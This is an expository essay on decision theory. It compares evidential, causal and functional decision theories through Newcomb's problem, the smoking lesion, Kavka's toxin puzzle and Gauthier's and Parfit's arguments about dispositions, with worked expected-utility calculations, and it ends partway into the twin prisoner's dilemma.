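# Dispositions, choices and subjunctive dependence in decision theory

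## Newcomb's problem, dispositions and the two standard decision theories

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure what will follow from her choice. Most decision theorists agree that she should choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of how good its possible outcomes are, weighted by how likely they are. They disagree about how to calculate those likelihoods. The disagreement makes no difference in most everyday choices, but it matters when somebody has predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction before she chooses. She may then do well or badly because of what sort of chooser she is, regardless of what her act causes.

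The best-known case of this kind is Newcomb's problem, devised by the physicist William Newcomb. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard of it from a mutual friend, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), and published an article on it in 1969. In the version used in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent stands in front of two boxes. One is clear and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor, who got 99% of his similar past forecasts right, has already forecast what she will do and has left. If he expected her to take only the opaque box, he put the million in it. If he expected her to take both, he left it empty. The agent knows all this. Should she take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing")?

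In Newcomb's problem and similar cases, a predictor forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast before she chooses. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) sets out the conditions that most writers on the problem would accept. Under these conditions, the predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. He may examine the agent and her history, but nobody can change the contents of the boxes afterwards. The agent then has ample time to think and can change her mind. She cares only about the money from this round, so she has no reason to build a reputation for later ones.

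Neal also assumes that the predictor is equally accurate about both kinds of chooser, and the calculations below depend on this assumption. Suppose that 99% of people took both boxes. A predictor who always predicted "both" would be right 99% of the time without any skill, but every one-boxer would find the opaque box empty. In Newcomb's problem, the 99% accuracy applies to each group separately, so 99% of one-boxers find the million and 99% of two-boxers find nothing in the opaque box.

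| | He expected one box | He expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column of the table, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. An option *dominates* another when it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some, so two-boxing dominates one-boxing here. But nearly everyone who takes one box ends up in the top left cell, and nearly everyone who takes both ends up in the bottom right.

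### Expected utility and two ways of calculating it

Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. To keep things simple, let one dollar be one unit of it. Write *a* for an act, *o* for a possible outcome, U(o) for the utility of that outcome and P for the agent's degree of belief. The expected utility of the act is then the sum, over all the outcomes, of

P(o if a) × U(o).

The "if a" is needed because the probabilities of outcomes can depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, so she may as well not study. Her mistake is to treat her chance of passing as the same whether or not she studies. The two standard theories differ on how the word "if" should be interpreted.

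Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on her choosing it. "If" means "given that", and the formula becomes the sum of

P(o | a) × U(o),

where P(o | a) is the ordinary conditional probability, the probability of *o* and *a* together divided by the probability of *a*. The agent imagines learning that she has done *a*, and asks how good that news would be.

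Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that she should choose the act whose effects have the highest expected utility, holding fixed everything that the act does not cause. The formula is the sum of

P(o | do(a)) × U(o).

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's expression do(a) stands for an intervention. The agent sets the act to *a* in her model of the world and recomputes only what the act causally affects. One older formulation of the theory, in Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981), starts from the idea that a person weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if she performed each act. These formulations can give different answers in special cases, but they agree in Newcomb's problem.

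Statisticians know this contrast well. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) writes the expected utility in EDT as E(U | A = a), the average utility among the people who do *a*. He writes the expected utility in CDT as E(U(a)), the average utility there would be if an outside intervention made everyone do *a*. The two averages are unequal whenever the people who do *a* differ beforehand from those who do not.

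Now the sums. For EDT, an agent who supposes that she takes one box should be 99% confident that it is full:

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

If she supposes that she takes both, she should be only 1% confident that the opaque box is full:

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

So an evidential decision theorist takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first of these figures, which is a slip. The same multiplication comes out correctly, at $990,000, a few pages later in their paper.)

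For CDT the 99% drops out. The predictor filled the box or left it empty some time ago, and nothing the agent does now will cause its contents to change. Let *p* be her probability that it is full. This number stays the same under do(one box) and do(both boxes), so the two expected utilities are

one box: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0

both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000.

The second line exceeds the first by $1,000, whatever the value of *p*. A causal decision theorist therefore takes both boxes, without needing to know how likely the million is. A predictor who can follow this reasoning will have left the opaque box empty, so the causal decision theorist will usually get $1,000.

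EDT and CDT disagree even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss. If he is right with probability *r*, one-boxing has an evidential expected utility of $1,000,000 × *r* and two-boxing has one of $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × *r*. These are equal when *r* is 0.5005, so the theories disagree whenever *r* is higher. Neal uses such modest predictors to argue that Newcomb's problem could happen in real life, with predictions based on ordinary statistical patterns.

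EDT cannot evaluate an option that the agent is certain she won't take. If she is certain that she will take both boxes, the probability of her taking one is zero, and a probability conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore assume that she has at least some doubt about what she will do, and the calculations above need the same assumption.

One-boxers argue that nearly everyone who took one box left with a million, and that the agent can do the same. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents the two-boxers' argument by imagining a friend who helped to prepare the boxes and knows what is inside. Suppose the friend has agreed to signal which choice would be better for the agent. If the opaque box is empty, the friend will signal "both", since that at least secures the thousand. If it is full, the friend will again signal "both".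 The agent knows in advance what this better-informed person would advise, so it seems that she should follow that advice without waiting for the signal, and even if no such friend exists. Nozick found that people split almost evenly, with many on each side thinking that the other half was just being silly. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favoured two boxes and 31.2% favoured one.

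### The smoking lesion

If Newcomb's problem were the only test, someone who trusted the one-boxers' record might settle on EDT. Causal decision theorists answer with a medical case. In the 1950s, tobacco companies tried to explain away the high rate of cancer among smokers by suggesting that some inherited condition caused both the cancer and the desire to smoke. The suggestion was false, but philosophers still use the hypothetical case in which it is true.

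In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the smoking lesion problem, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and causes a fatal lung cancer in 99% of those who have it. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time, and smoking itself does no harm. An agent who cannot tell whether she has the lesion must decide whether to smoke. She gets $1,000 worth of utility from smoking and $1,000,000 worth from not dying of cancer.

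Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone who smokes has the lesion and nobody who refrains has it. The expected values under EDT are then the same as in Newcomb's problem, with $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking. An evidential decision theorist refrains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A causal decision theorist smokes, because her choice does not affect whether she has the lesion. Under CDT, her probability of cancer is the same number *p* on either choice, so the expected value of smoking is $1,000 higher.

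Most people who consider this case side with CDT. By refraining, the agent gives up a pleasure without changing her chance of cancer. Statisticians would call the lesion a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate although neither causes the other. Lewis, one of the founders of CDT, called the policy behind refraining "managing the news", meaning that the agent arranges to get good news about something she can't control.

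The smoking case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. In both, something that the agent's act cannot affect has fixed whether she gets the $1,000,000, and she then decides whether to accept a sure $1,000 on top. The payoffs and probabilities are also the same. Gibbard and Harper argued from this likeness that a rational agent cannot consistently take one box and also smoke. If she leaves the $1,000 behind because one-boxing goes together with a full box, she ought to give up smoking because refraining goes together with healthy lungs. If she thinks the reasoning about smoking is silly, a causal decision theorist will ask why it is any better in Newcomb's problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls one-boxing and refraining *auspicious* acts, which are signs of something good, and two-boxing and smoking *efficacious* acts, which actually get the agent something.

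Evidential decision theorists reply with the tickle defence. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a desire to smoke, then an agent who feels that desire (the "tickle") already has evidence that she has the lesion, and acting on the desire gives her no more. Once she takes the desire into account, smoking and cancer are no longer correlated for her, and EDT allows her to smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and call the case badly confused. They argue that nobody would smoke in a population of evidential decision theorists, so the correlation that is supposed to deter them could not exist. These complaints are fair, and they make the lesion case a weaker objection to EDT than it first appears. They weaken the comparison with Newcomb's problem less, since a version of EDT that uses the tickle defence to smoke can also end up taking both boxes.

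Yudkowsky and Soares deny that Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion are alike in the way that matters, because a predictor builds a model of the agent and reasons about what she will do, while a lesion does not. They think that an agent can consistently take one box and smoke, and their functional decision theory (FDT) is meant to explain why.

### Dispositions and their ties to a prediction

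The predictor cannot observe the choice, because it has not happened yet. He has to rely on something that already exists, and the obvious candidate is the agent's disposition, a standing feature of her that settles how she would choose in a given kind of situation. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a woman can likewise be disposed to one-box all her life without ever seeing the boxes. Her disposition may be a blind habit, but it can also consist in the way she reasons, in which case she acts on it by thinking the problem through and reaching the conclusion she was always going to reach.

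A predictor is reliable if his forecasts match people's choices, whatever the reason for the match. There are at least three possible reasons.

The agent's disposition may cause both the forecast and her choice. In the philosopher Howard Sobel's version of the story, which Barnett quotes in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, the forecast is made by a psychologist who may rely on a detailed study of the agent's childhood or on her responses to inkblot tests. Her character shaped those responses on Friday, and therefore the forecast based on them, and it also shapes her choice on Monday.

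The prediction can also match the agent's disposition through correlation alone. Neal's predictor may consult a person's age, grades and birthplace. Suppose that most people from one town are one-boxers, and that the predictor bases his forecast on the town. His forecast will tend to match the agent's disposition, but the disposition played no part in producing it, since he would have predicted the same for anyone else from that town.

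The predictor may instead compute the same function as the agent. Her reasoning can be treated as a procedure that takes in her beliefs, goals and observations and outputs a choice. A predictor who knows the procedure well enough can run it himself to find her choice. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither display affects the other, and the calculators may have different designs, but if both work correctly they will show the same number.

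A single predictor can combine these. If he scans the agent's brain and then simulates it, her disposition helps cause his forecast, and he also computes what she will compute.

The theories differ over which of these ties a chooser may count when she asks what would follow from taking one box. Barnett frames this as the question of what she should hold fixed while she compares her options. An evidential decision theorist lets the forecast vary with her choice as long as the choice is evidence about the forecast, however that evidence arises. A causal decision theorist holds the forecast fixed, because on every one of these stories it was finished before she acted and her act is not among its causes. Neither therefore needs to ask how the predictor works, but a functional decision theorist does. She lets the forecast vary with her choice when the predictor has computed the same function that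 she is now computing, a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. She treats a bare correlation with her home town as she would treat the lesion.

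## Good dispositions and the acts they lead to

Suppose that the agent in Newcomb's problem hears about it a week before the predictor studies her, and is offered a pill that will make her a reliable one-boxer. A causal decision theorist will take the pill. It changes what the predictor will find and so helps cause his prediction, which means that the CDT calculation now takes his 99% accuracy into account. With the pill she can expect $990,000, and without it $11,000, the same figures that EDT gives in front of the boxes. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit herself to one-boxing before the prediction should do so.

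A week later she stands in front of the boxes, and a causal decision theorist will say that she ought to take both, since her disposition can no longer affect what is in them. On this view it was rational to take the pill, but it is irrational to do what the pill makes her do. The two verdicts are consistent because they concern two choices with different effects. Taking the pill probably got her a million dollars, while leaving the clear box loses her a thousand. Other philosophers find it hard to believe that both verdicts are right. They argue that if it is best to be a one-boxer, taking one box cannot be a mistake.

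### Forecasts that came too early

The pill gives her only limited protection. Suppose she can rewrite her decision procedure however she likes, and does so at noon, while she is still a causal decision theorist. One predictor examined her at eleven o'clock and another will examine her at one. Both are 99% accurate. She has a strong reason to make her future self take one box from the one o'clock predictor, because the rewriting will affect what he sees. It can't affect the eleven o'clock forecast, which already exists, so her future self would only lose money by leaving a box behind. She will therefore write a procedure that takes one box if the forecast was made after noon and both boxes if it was made before. The eleven o'clock predictor has probably foreseen this and left his opaque box empty.

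Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, describes a predictor who makes her forecast before the agent is born. No pill or rewriting can affect that forecast, so a causal decision theorist with unlimited powers of commitment will still take both boxes and get $1,000. One-boxers regard the noon boundary as arbitrary, since the two predictors may use the same method and be equally accurate. A causal decision theorist will answer that the boundary separates what she could still influence from what she couldn't.

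### Binding

Philosophers also call commitment *binding*. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) uses a puzzle with no predictor to show how valuable binding can be. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, so that he finishes. She may keep any finite number of pieces, but if she takes infinitely many she is expelled from Eden. In Meacham's version, the first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the next 1/4, and so on, while expulsion is worth −10.

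Eve is sure that taking one piece will not influence what she does about the others. Whatever she does later, she does better by taking the piece in front of her. This holds for every piece, so she takes them all, gains 1, loses 10 and ends up at −9. If she could have bound herself at the start to take only the first million pieces, she would have eaten nearly the whole apple and stayed in Eden.

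Arntzenius and his co-authors are causal decision theorists, and they conclude that Eve makes no irrational choice. To make this easier to accept, they replace her with an infinite team of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about a single piece. Adviser 37 cannot affect what the others recommend, so he should recommend taking piece 37. Every adviser reasons well and Eve still loses Eden. They think that rational people should welcome a power to bind themselves, but that lacking it is no failure of rationality. (Schwarz reads them as holding that ideally rational agents need this power, which is more than they wrote.)

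Meacham generalises their defence into a rule he calls the Binding Principle. If a theory gives a bad result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the result does not count against the theory. He rejects the rule because, although Eve would have been fine if she could have bound herself, that would have been a different situation from the one she was in. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, likewise treats a choice as a different decision problem if the agent has a drug or device for committing herself.

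Meacham does grant that nobody should blame a theory for a disaster that no theory could avoid without binding. But some theories do avoid it. In his *cohesive decision theory*, an agent performs the act that belongs to the policy she would have bound herself to at the outset, if she had been able to. A policy here is a complete plan for every decision she might face. The value of a policy S is the sum, over all the possible worlds w, of

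ic(w : S) × iu(w),

where iu(w) is the utility she initially gave to w, and ic(w : S) is her initial degree of belief in w on the supposition that she follows S. "Initial" can mean something like "before she had any evidence at all". If she treats the supposition as evidence, she will take one box even when the predictor worked before her birth, since from that starting point one-boxers are still the people most likely to find a full box. She needs neither a pill nor unusual willpower.

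Arntzenius and colleagues could reply that this rule saves Eve only by letting her turn down a piece of apple that would have done her no harm. The two sides disagree about whether turning it down can be rational.

### What a bound agent does when she reaches the boxes

Meacham points out that "binding" covers two abilities. An agent may have extra options, such as ropes and pills, that take her straight to the result of some plan. Or she may have extra willpower, so that she has the same options as everyone else but sticks to her plan. Arntzenius and colleagues must mean the extra options. An agent who always obeys CDT could not use willpower to carry out a plan that violates CDT, because she would then stop obeying CDT.

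Edward McClennen's theory of *resolute choice*, which he develops in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), is based on willpower. A resolute chooser settles on the plan that looks best at the outset and later carries it out because she settled on it, even where a fresh calculation would favour something else. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he expected the Sirens to change his mind, but if he had been resolute, he could have kept to his plan without being tied. McClennen thinks that a resolute person is still choosing when she keeps to her plan, and that she chooses rationally.

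Schwarz describes the same moment differently. He writes that an agent who binds herself turns her future self into an automaton, which carries out the plan at the boxes without deliberating. A rational agent may therefore end up one-boxing, but she cannot rationally *decide* to one-box. A causal decision theorist can then admit that the ideal agent walks away with one box and still keep their whole account of rational choice. But this works only for commitments that leave no decision to make. Many one-boxers think the problem through in front of the boxes and find the argument for one box convincing each time. They have the disposition that the predictor rewards, and they are plainly making a decision.

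Schwarz also doubts that people should bind themselves to one-boxing on the off chance that they meet Newcomb's predictor, since they might instead meet a predictor who rewards two-boxers.

### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, separates a useful intention from a useful act. A billionaire offers to pay the agent a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scan will determine whether she has the intention. She does not have to drink the toxin to get the money, and she will know whether she has been paid hours before she is due to drink it. The rules forbid hypnosis, side bets and anything else that would give her a separate reason to drink.

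The billionaire pays a million dollars for the intention to drink the toxin, not for drinking it, and drinking it would only make the agent ill for a day. A clear-headed agent can see at midnight that by the afternoon she will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. Kavka concluded that she cannot form the intention, however much she wants to. People form intentions based on reasons for doing the thing intended, and a reward for having the intention is not such a reason.

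Barnes (1997), in *Constraint Games and the Orthodox Theory of Rationality*, separates "behaviour games" such as Newcomb's problem, in which the host rewards a predicted act, from "disposition games" such as Kavka's, in which the host rewards a state of mind. He argues that in a disposition game, someone who accepts the orthodox theory of rationality can profit from weakness of will by cultivating a resolve to drink the toxin that is strong enough to count as an intention at midnight but weak enough to overcome in the afternoon. She then gets the million without drinking, while a person with more principled resolve gets the million and drinks. In behaviour games the principled person does slightly better. Barnes adds that in practice his advice can look just like McClennen's, since both recommend building up resolve. They disagree about the acts that result from this resolve, which an orthodox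 theorist still condemns as irrational.

Barnes also counts Parfit's hitchhiker among the disposition games. In this case, a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if she trusts him to pay her later. Greene gives a reason to doubt this classification. A driver who wants a reward cares about the traveller's present intention only as a sign of what he will do when he gets home, and she will leave him stranded if she expects him to change his mind. Greene therefore argues that such cases depend on reliably predicting the act, and that reading someone's intentions is only one way to do that. This seems right about most bargains, but Kavka's billionaire is unusual in paying for an intention without caring what follows from it.

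### Gauthier's constrained maximisation

The philosopher David Gauthier wanted to show that self-interested people have reason to keep their agreements. In an example he adapted from Hume, two farmers will both gain if they help each other with the harvest. But the farmer whose crop ripens first has nothing to gain from returning the help once his own crop is in, and if his neighbour foresees this, she won't help him.

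In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) compares two sorts of people. A *straightforward maximiser* always performs the act with the highest expected utility for herself. A *constrained maximiser* does her part in a mutually beneficial arrangement if, given how likely the others are to cooperate, she expects to get more by doing so than she would if nobody cooperated. She does her part whether or not she would gain even more by cheating. If she expects the others to cheat, she behaves like a straightforward maximiser, which makes her hard to exploit.

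Gauthier compares them using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. One player's payoffs are as follows, with 1 > u'' > u' > 0.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | u'' | 0 |
| She defects | 1 | u' |

Suppose first that everyone can see everyone else's disposition, and let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. A straightforward maximiser finds no partners and always gets u'. A constrained maximiser gets u'' when she meets another constrained maximiser and u' otherwise, so she averages ru'' + (1 − r)u', which is more than u' whenever *r* is above zero. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, points out that the argument depends on this transparency, because otherwise a straightforward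 maximiser could pass for a constrained one.

Real people are harder to read, and Gauthier assumes only that they are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but without certainty. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet recognise each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that, when a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, he sees through her and she fails to see through him, so that she cooperates and he defects. In all other meetings both defect. The constrained maximiser's expected utility is then

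u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu'.

She starts from the u' of joint defection, gains u'' − u' when she finds a partner, and loses u' when somebody exploits her. The straightforward maximiser's expected utility is

u' + rq(1 − u'),

because he gains 1 − u' each time he exploits a constrained maximiser. Her total exceeds his when

rp(u'' − u') > rq(1 − u') + (1 − r)qu'.

Dividing both sides by rq(u'' − u') gives Gauthier's condition:

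p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u'/[r(u'' − u')].

The first term on the right is the ratio of the gain from cheating a cooperator to the gain from cooperating, and it is always greater than 1. The second term reflects the risk of exploitation and grows as constrained maximisers become rarer.

With u' = 1/3, u'' = 2/3 and half the population constrained maximisers, the right-hand side is 2 + 1, so p/q must exceed 3. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, constrained maximisers average about 0.43 and straightforward maximisers 0.40. If people are worse at recognising each other's dispositions, so that *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.3, straightforward maximisers average about 0.43 and constrained maximisers 0.38. If only one person in ten is a constrained maximiser, p/q must exceed 11. Whether Gauthier's disposition is advantageous therefore depends on how well people can recognise each other's dispositions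 and on how many of them are constrained maximisers.

Mintoff collects several objections to this part of the argument. If two constrained maximisers will each cooperate if and only if she expects the other to, and both know this, it still does not follow that either will expect cooperation, so they may never cooperate. Defining a constrained maximiser as someone who cooperates with constrained maximisers would also be circular. Richmond Campbell proposed identifying such people by a separate trait, such as their readiness to return a favour when they move second and have seen what the other player did. Another objection is that Gauthier lets an agent treat other people's dispositions as fixed while she chooses her own, but not their acts.

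He also lets her choose between only two dispositions. Mintoff expects that if she had more to choose from, the best one would still not be straightforward maximisation, but it would not be Gauthier's either. The philosophical question would remain, because a person with any such disposition will sometimes act against her own interests.

### From the best disposition to the rational act

Gauthier needs two further premises to get from the claim that a disposition to cooperate benefits the agent to the conclusion that cooperating is rational. The first is that a disposition is rational if the agent can expect to do at least as well with it as with any other. The second, which MacIntosh (1991) calls the Inheritance Principle in *Retaliation Rationalized*, is that an act inherits the rationality of the disposition it expresses. In Newcomb's problem, these premises imply that it is rational to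 take one box even though the predictor has already left, because one-boxing expresses the disposition that it was best to have.

MacIntosh tests the argument on another of Kavka's cases, the deterrence dilemma. The leader of a nuclear power wants only to minimize total harm. A sincere intention to retaliate would probably prevent an attack, but if the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill more people and save nobody. Gauthier argued that forming the intention is rational and that nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, so retaliating must be rational too. Kavka agreed that a rational person cannot simply form an intention to act irrationally, but he was sure that retaliating would be irrational, so he concluded that a rational leader cannot directly form the intention. David Lewis thought that the intention could be rational and the retaliation irrational, so he rejected the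 Inheritance Principle.

The philosopher Mark Vorobej replies differently, accepting both of Gauthier's premises for the sake of argument. Before the attack, the best disposition for the leader is to retaliate. Once the missiles are in the air, that disposition has failed, and the best one is now peaceful. An agent who acts on the best disposition will therefore drop the old one and not retaliate, and an enemy who can foresee this will not be deterred. Gauthier would answer that it is best to be someone who does not reconsider. MacIntosh replies that being such a person was also best only before the attack.

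MacIntosh proposes that the leader should change her preferences. If different preferences would serve her present ones better, it is rational for her to acquire them, and her later act will then be the best one by her new preferences. This keeps the rule that rational acts maximise expected utility. But it requires her to come to want the retaliation she now abhors, which many will find no easier to accept than Gauthier's conclusion.

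### Parfit's threat-ignorer

Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* makes the most forceful attack on the Inheritance Principle. Two people live on a desert island and can read each other's characters perfectly. One becomes a threat-fulfiller, who carries out her threats however much doing so harms her, and tries to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb. His only way to stay free is to become a threat-ignorer. He succeeds, and because she can see that threats no longer work on him, he has every reason to expect her to stop making them. Then, in a momentary lapse, she threatens to blow them both up unless he gives her a coconut. If he acts on his disposition and ignores the threat, they will both die. Parfit thinks that he was rational to acquire the disposition but would be irrational to act on it.

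When Parfit first put this case to him, Gauthier accepted that the man should ignore the threat. He held at the time that it is rational to act on a disposition if one acquired it in the reasonable belief that it would make one's life go better. He later added that one must still have reason to think this belief was true. On this revised view, the man may hand over the coconut, because he can see from the threat that his disposition was a disaster.

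Parfit then changes the story so that, without the disposition, the man would have obeyed an earlier order and died. Acquiring the disposition did make his life go better, so on Gauthier's amended view he should still ignore the threat and be blown up. Suppose also that a rescue party has just landed, so he will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. It is hard to see why he should act on a disposition that will now kill him just because it once saved him.

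Gauthier could weaken his view further and hold that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it makes one's life go better. The man could then rationally give up the coconut, but the farmer could also rationally break his promise. Being trustworthy helped the farmer while he was negotiating for his neighbour's help, but once his crop is in, it is a burden if he can break his word secretly. Gauthier could then no longer show that it is always rational to keep agreements, which was his aim. He could also no longer defend one-boxing, because by the time the agent chooses, her one-boxing disposition can do her no further good and is about to cost her $1,000.

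The man might say in his defense that his disposition is too strong to overcome. Parfit allows that this could spare him some kinds of criticism, but it would not make his act rational. In the relevant sense, people could have acted otherwise if nothing but their own desires and dispositions stopped them.

Parfit's other example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees him take it, knows what it does, realises that threats are now pointless and prepares to leave. Meanwhile, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The robber is already convinced, so these acts do nothing to persuade him. Taking the drug was rational, and the Inheritance Principle implies that the beatings and the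 burning are rational too, since they express the most advantageous state the man could be in. Parfit finds this implication very hard to believe.

Gauthier's reply to this sort of objection, which he first made to Lewis, is that a person who accepts a policy cannot consistently reject the acts it requires. Parfit answers that the policy does not require these acts, because the man's insanity deters the robber and the beatings are an unwelcome side effect of it. A person can accept a policy and its side effects and still think that each of those acts is irrational.

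This answer is convincing about the drugged father but less so about Newcomb's problem, where a skilled predictor gives the million to people who really will take one box. Chappell suggests in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* that a two-boxer envies the one-boxer's disposition rather than her choice. The two-boxer wishes she had that disposition so that the predictor would fill the box and she could then unexpectedly take both. But an accurate predictor makes that combination very unlikely, and someone who would take both boxes at the last moment does not fully have the disposition. Parfit could accept this and treat the lost $1,000 as the price of the disposition. It can be rational to agree to that loss beforehand and still be irrational to give up the $1,000 once the box has been filled and nobody can enforce the agreement.

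Gauthier also argued that people would do better if they believed his theory of rationality instead of the usual self-interest theory, and that, according to the usual theory, they should therefore believe his. Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's objection that this argument does not show that Gauthier's theory is true. If the usual theory is true, Gauthier's is false, because the two are incompatible. If the usual theory is false, its implications about what people should believe do not matter.

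### Keeping assurances and dropping threats

By 1994 Gauthier had come to think that his original theory justified too much. MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, compares the two versions. On the 1984 version, it is rational to form an intention if forming it maximises expected utility, and rational to carry it out if it was rational to form. On the 1994 version, it is rational for an agent to form an intention only if she expects that carrying it out will leave her better off than if she had never formed it, and rational to carry it out only if she still expects this when the time comes to act.

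The farmer who got help with his harvest passes the new test. In the payoffs used above, he gets 2/3 if he returns the favour, and he would have got 1/3 if he had never offered to. It does not matter that he could now get 1 by cheating. The leader who threatens retaliation fails because, if the attack comes, carrying out the threat leaves her worse off than if she had never made it. Gauthier could thus keep his defence of promises while giving up his defence of nuclear retaliation, which many readers had taken as proof of a flaw in his theory.

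The 1994 test for separating assurances from threats also excludes some assurances that are worth giving. MacIntosh imagines a partner who will make it 80% likely that he cooperates first, provided that the agent makes it certain that she will cooperate after him. With the same payoffs, committing herself is worth 0.8 × 2/3, or about 0.53, while staying out is worth 1/3. But one time in five she will have to cooperate with someone she knows has defected, and she will get nothing. Carrying out the intention would then leave her worse off than if she had never formed it, so the test rules it out. Gauthier admitted that his theory excludes such arrangements. He had first argued that the best disposition makes its acts rational, but his later theory rules out some dispositions that have the best prospects.

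### Fisher's disposition-based decision theory

Fisher, in *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, tries to give Gauthier's idea a better foundation. Roughly, he holds that an act is rational if it comes from the disposition that it would have been best to have at an earlier time he calls the critical point. This is the last natural opportunity before the choice for dispositions to be shaped in the ordinary way. In Newcomb's problem, he places it before the predictor starts working on the prediction. The best disposition to have at that time is one-boxing, so it is rational to take one box now, even if the agent never thought about the matter beforehand.

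Fisher concedes that intuitions about cases give no strong reason to prefer either his theory or CDT. He argues instead that his theory better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality. A follower of Parfit need not accept this claim about the purpose of calling acts rational. She can agree that people have good reason to praise and encourage one-boxers and still say that the one-boxer in front of the boxes is making a mistake.

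The critical point also makes early forecasts a problem again. If a predictor recorded the state of the world before the agent was born, every opportunity to shape her dispositions came after his forecast. Fisher could move the critical point to before her birth and ask which dispositions it would have been best for the world to produce in her. But he would then no longer be discussing the ordinary shaping of dispositions, and he would need another reason for choosing that date.

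Schwarz groups Fisher's theory with Meacham's cohesive decision theory and FDT, since in all three an agent chooses as people who do well would be disposed to choose. Unlike Fisher's theory, FDT has no critical point, so its advice is the same whether the predictor worked through the agent's reasoning this morning or a century before she was born.

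## What subjunctive dependence is

Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each *subjunctively depends* on that function. Because of this definition, FDT can ignore when a forecast was made.

A function in this sense assigns exactly one output to each input. Addition assigns 7336 to the pair 6288 and 1048. Which function a system computes doesn't depend on how it gets from input to output. There are many methods for sorting a list, for example, and all the correct ones compute the same function. An agent's *decision function* is the function her reasoning computes when she makes a choice.

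The word "subjunctive" refers to the grammar of "if it were so". Yudkowsky and Soares mean more than that an observer can infer one thing from another. They mean that the behaviour of both systems would be different if the function had a different output. (This is an odd thing to suppose, since 6288 + 1048 could not have been anything but 7336.)

### Two calculators and a scribe

If one of the two calculators is in Paris and the other is in Tokyo, anyone who sees 7336 on one can be nearly sure that the other also shows 7336, because both displays depend on the same sum.

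Suppose a scribe in Paris writes down whatever her calculator displays. Her note depends causally on the display, because she would have written a different number if the display had been different. Yudkowsky and Soares say it also depends subjunctively on the display, and they treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence.

Tampering with the Paris calculator shows how the scribe differs from the Tokyo calculator. If somebody sticks a label reading 9999 over the Paris display, the scribe will write 9999, but the Tokyo calculator will still show 7336. If the sum had somehow been 7337, both calculators would have shown 7337 and the scribe would have written 7337. The Tokyo display therefore depends on the sum but not on the Paris display, while the scribe's note depends on both.

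Finally, suppose that both calculators happen to be pink. If the scribe had bought a green one, the calculator in Tokyo would still be pink, so neither colour depends on the other in any sense. A functional decision theorist ignores matches like this but takes into account the link between the two displays.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Yudkowsky and Soares introduce FDT with a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. The agent's payoffs are as follows, and the twin's mirror them.

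| | The twin cooperates | The twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the four sums from Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the forecast. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

A causal decision theorist reasons that nothing she does can affect what happens in the other room. Defecting earns her $1,000 more whether the twin cooperates ($1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000) or defects ($1,000 instead of nothing), so she defects. The twin reasons the same way, and each leaves with $1,000.

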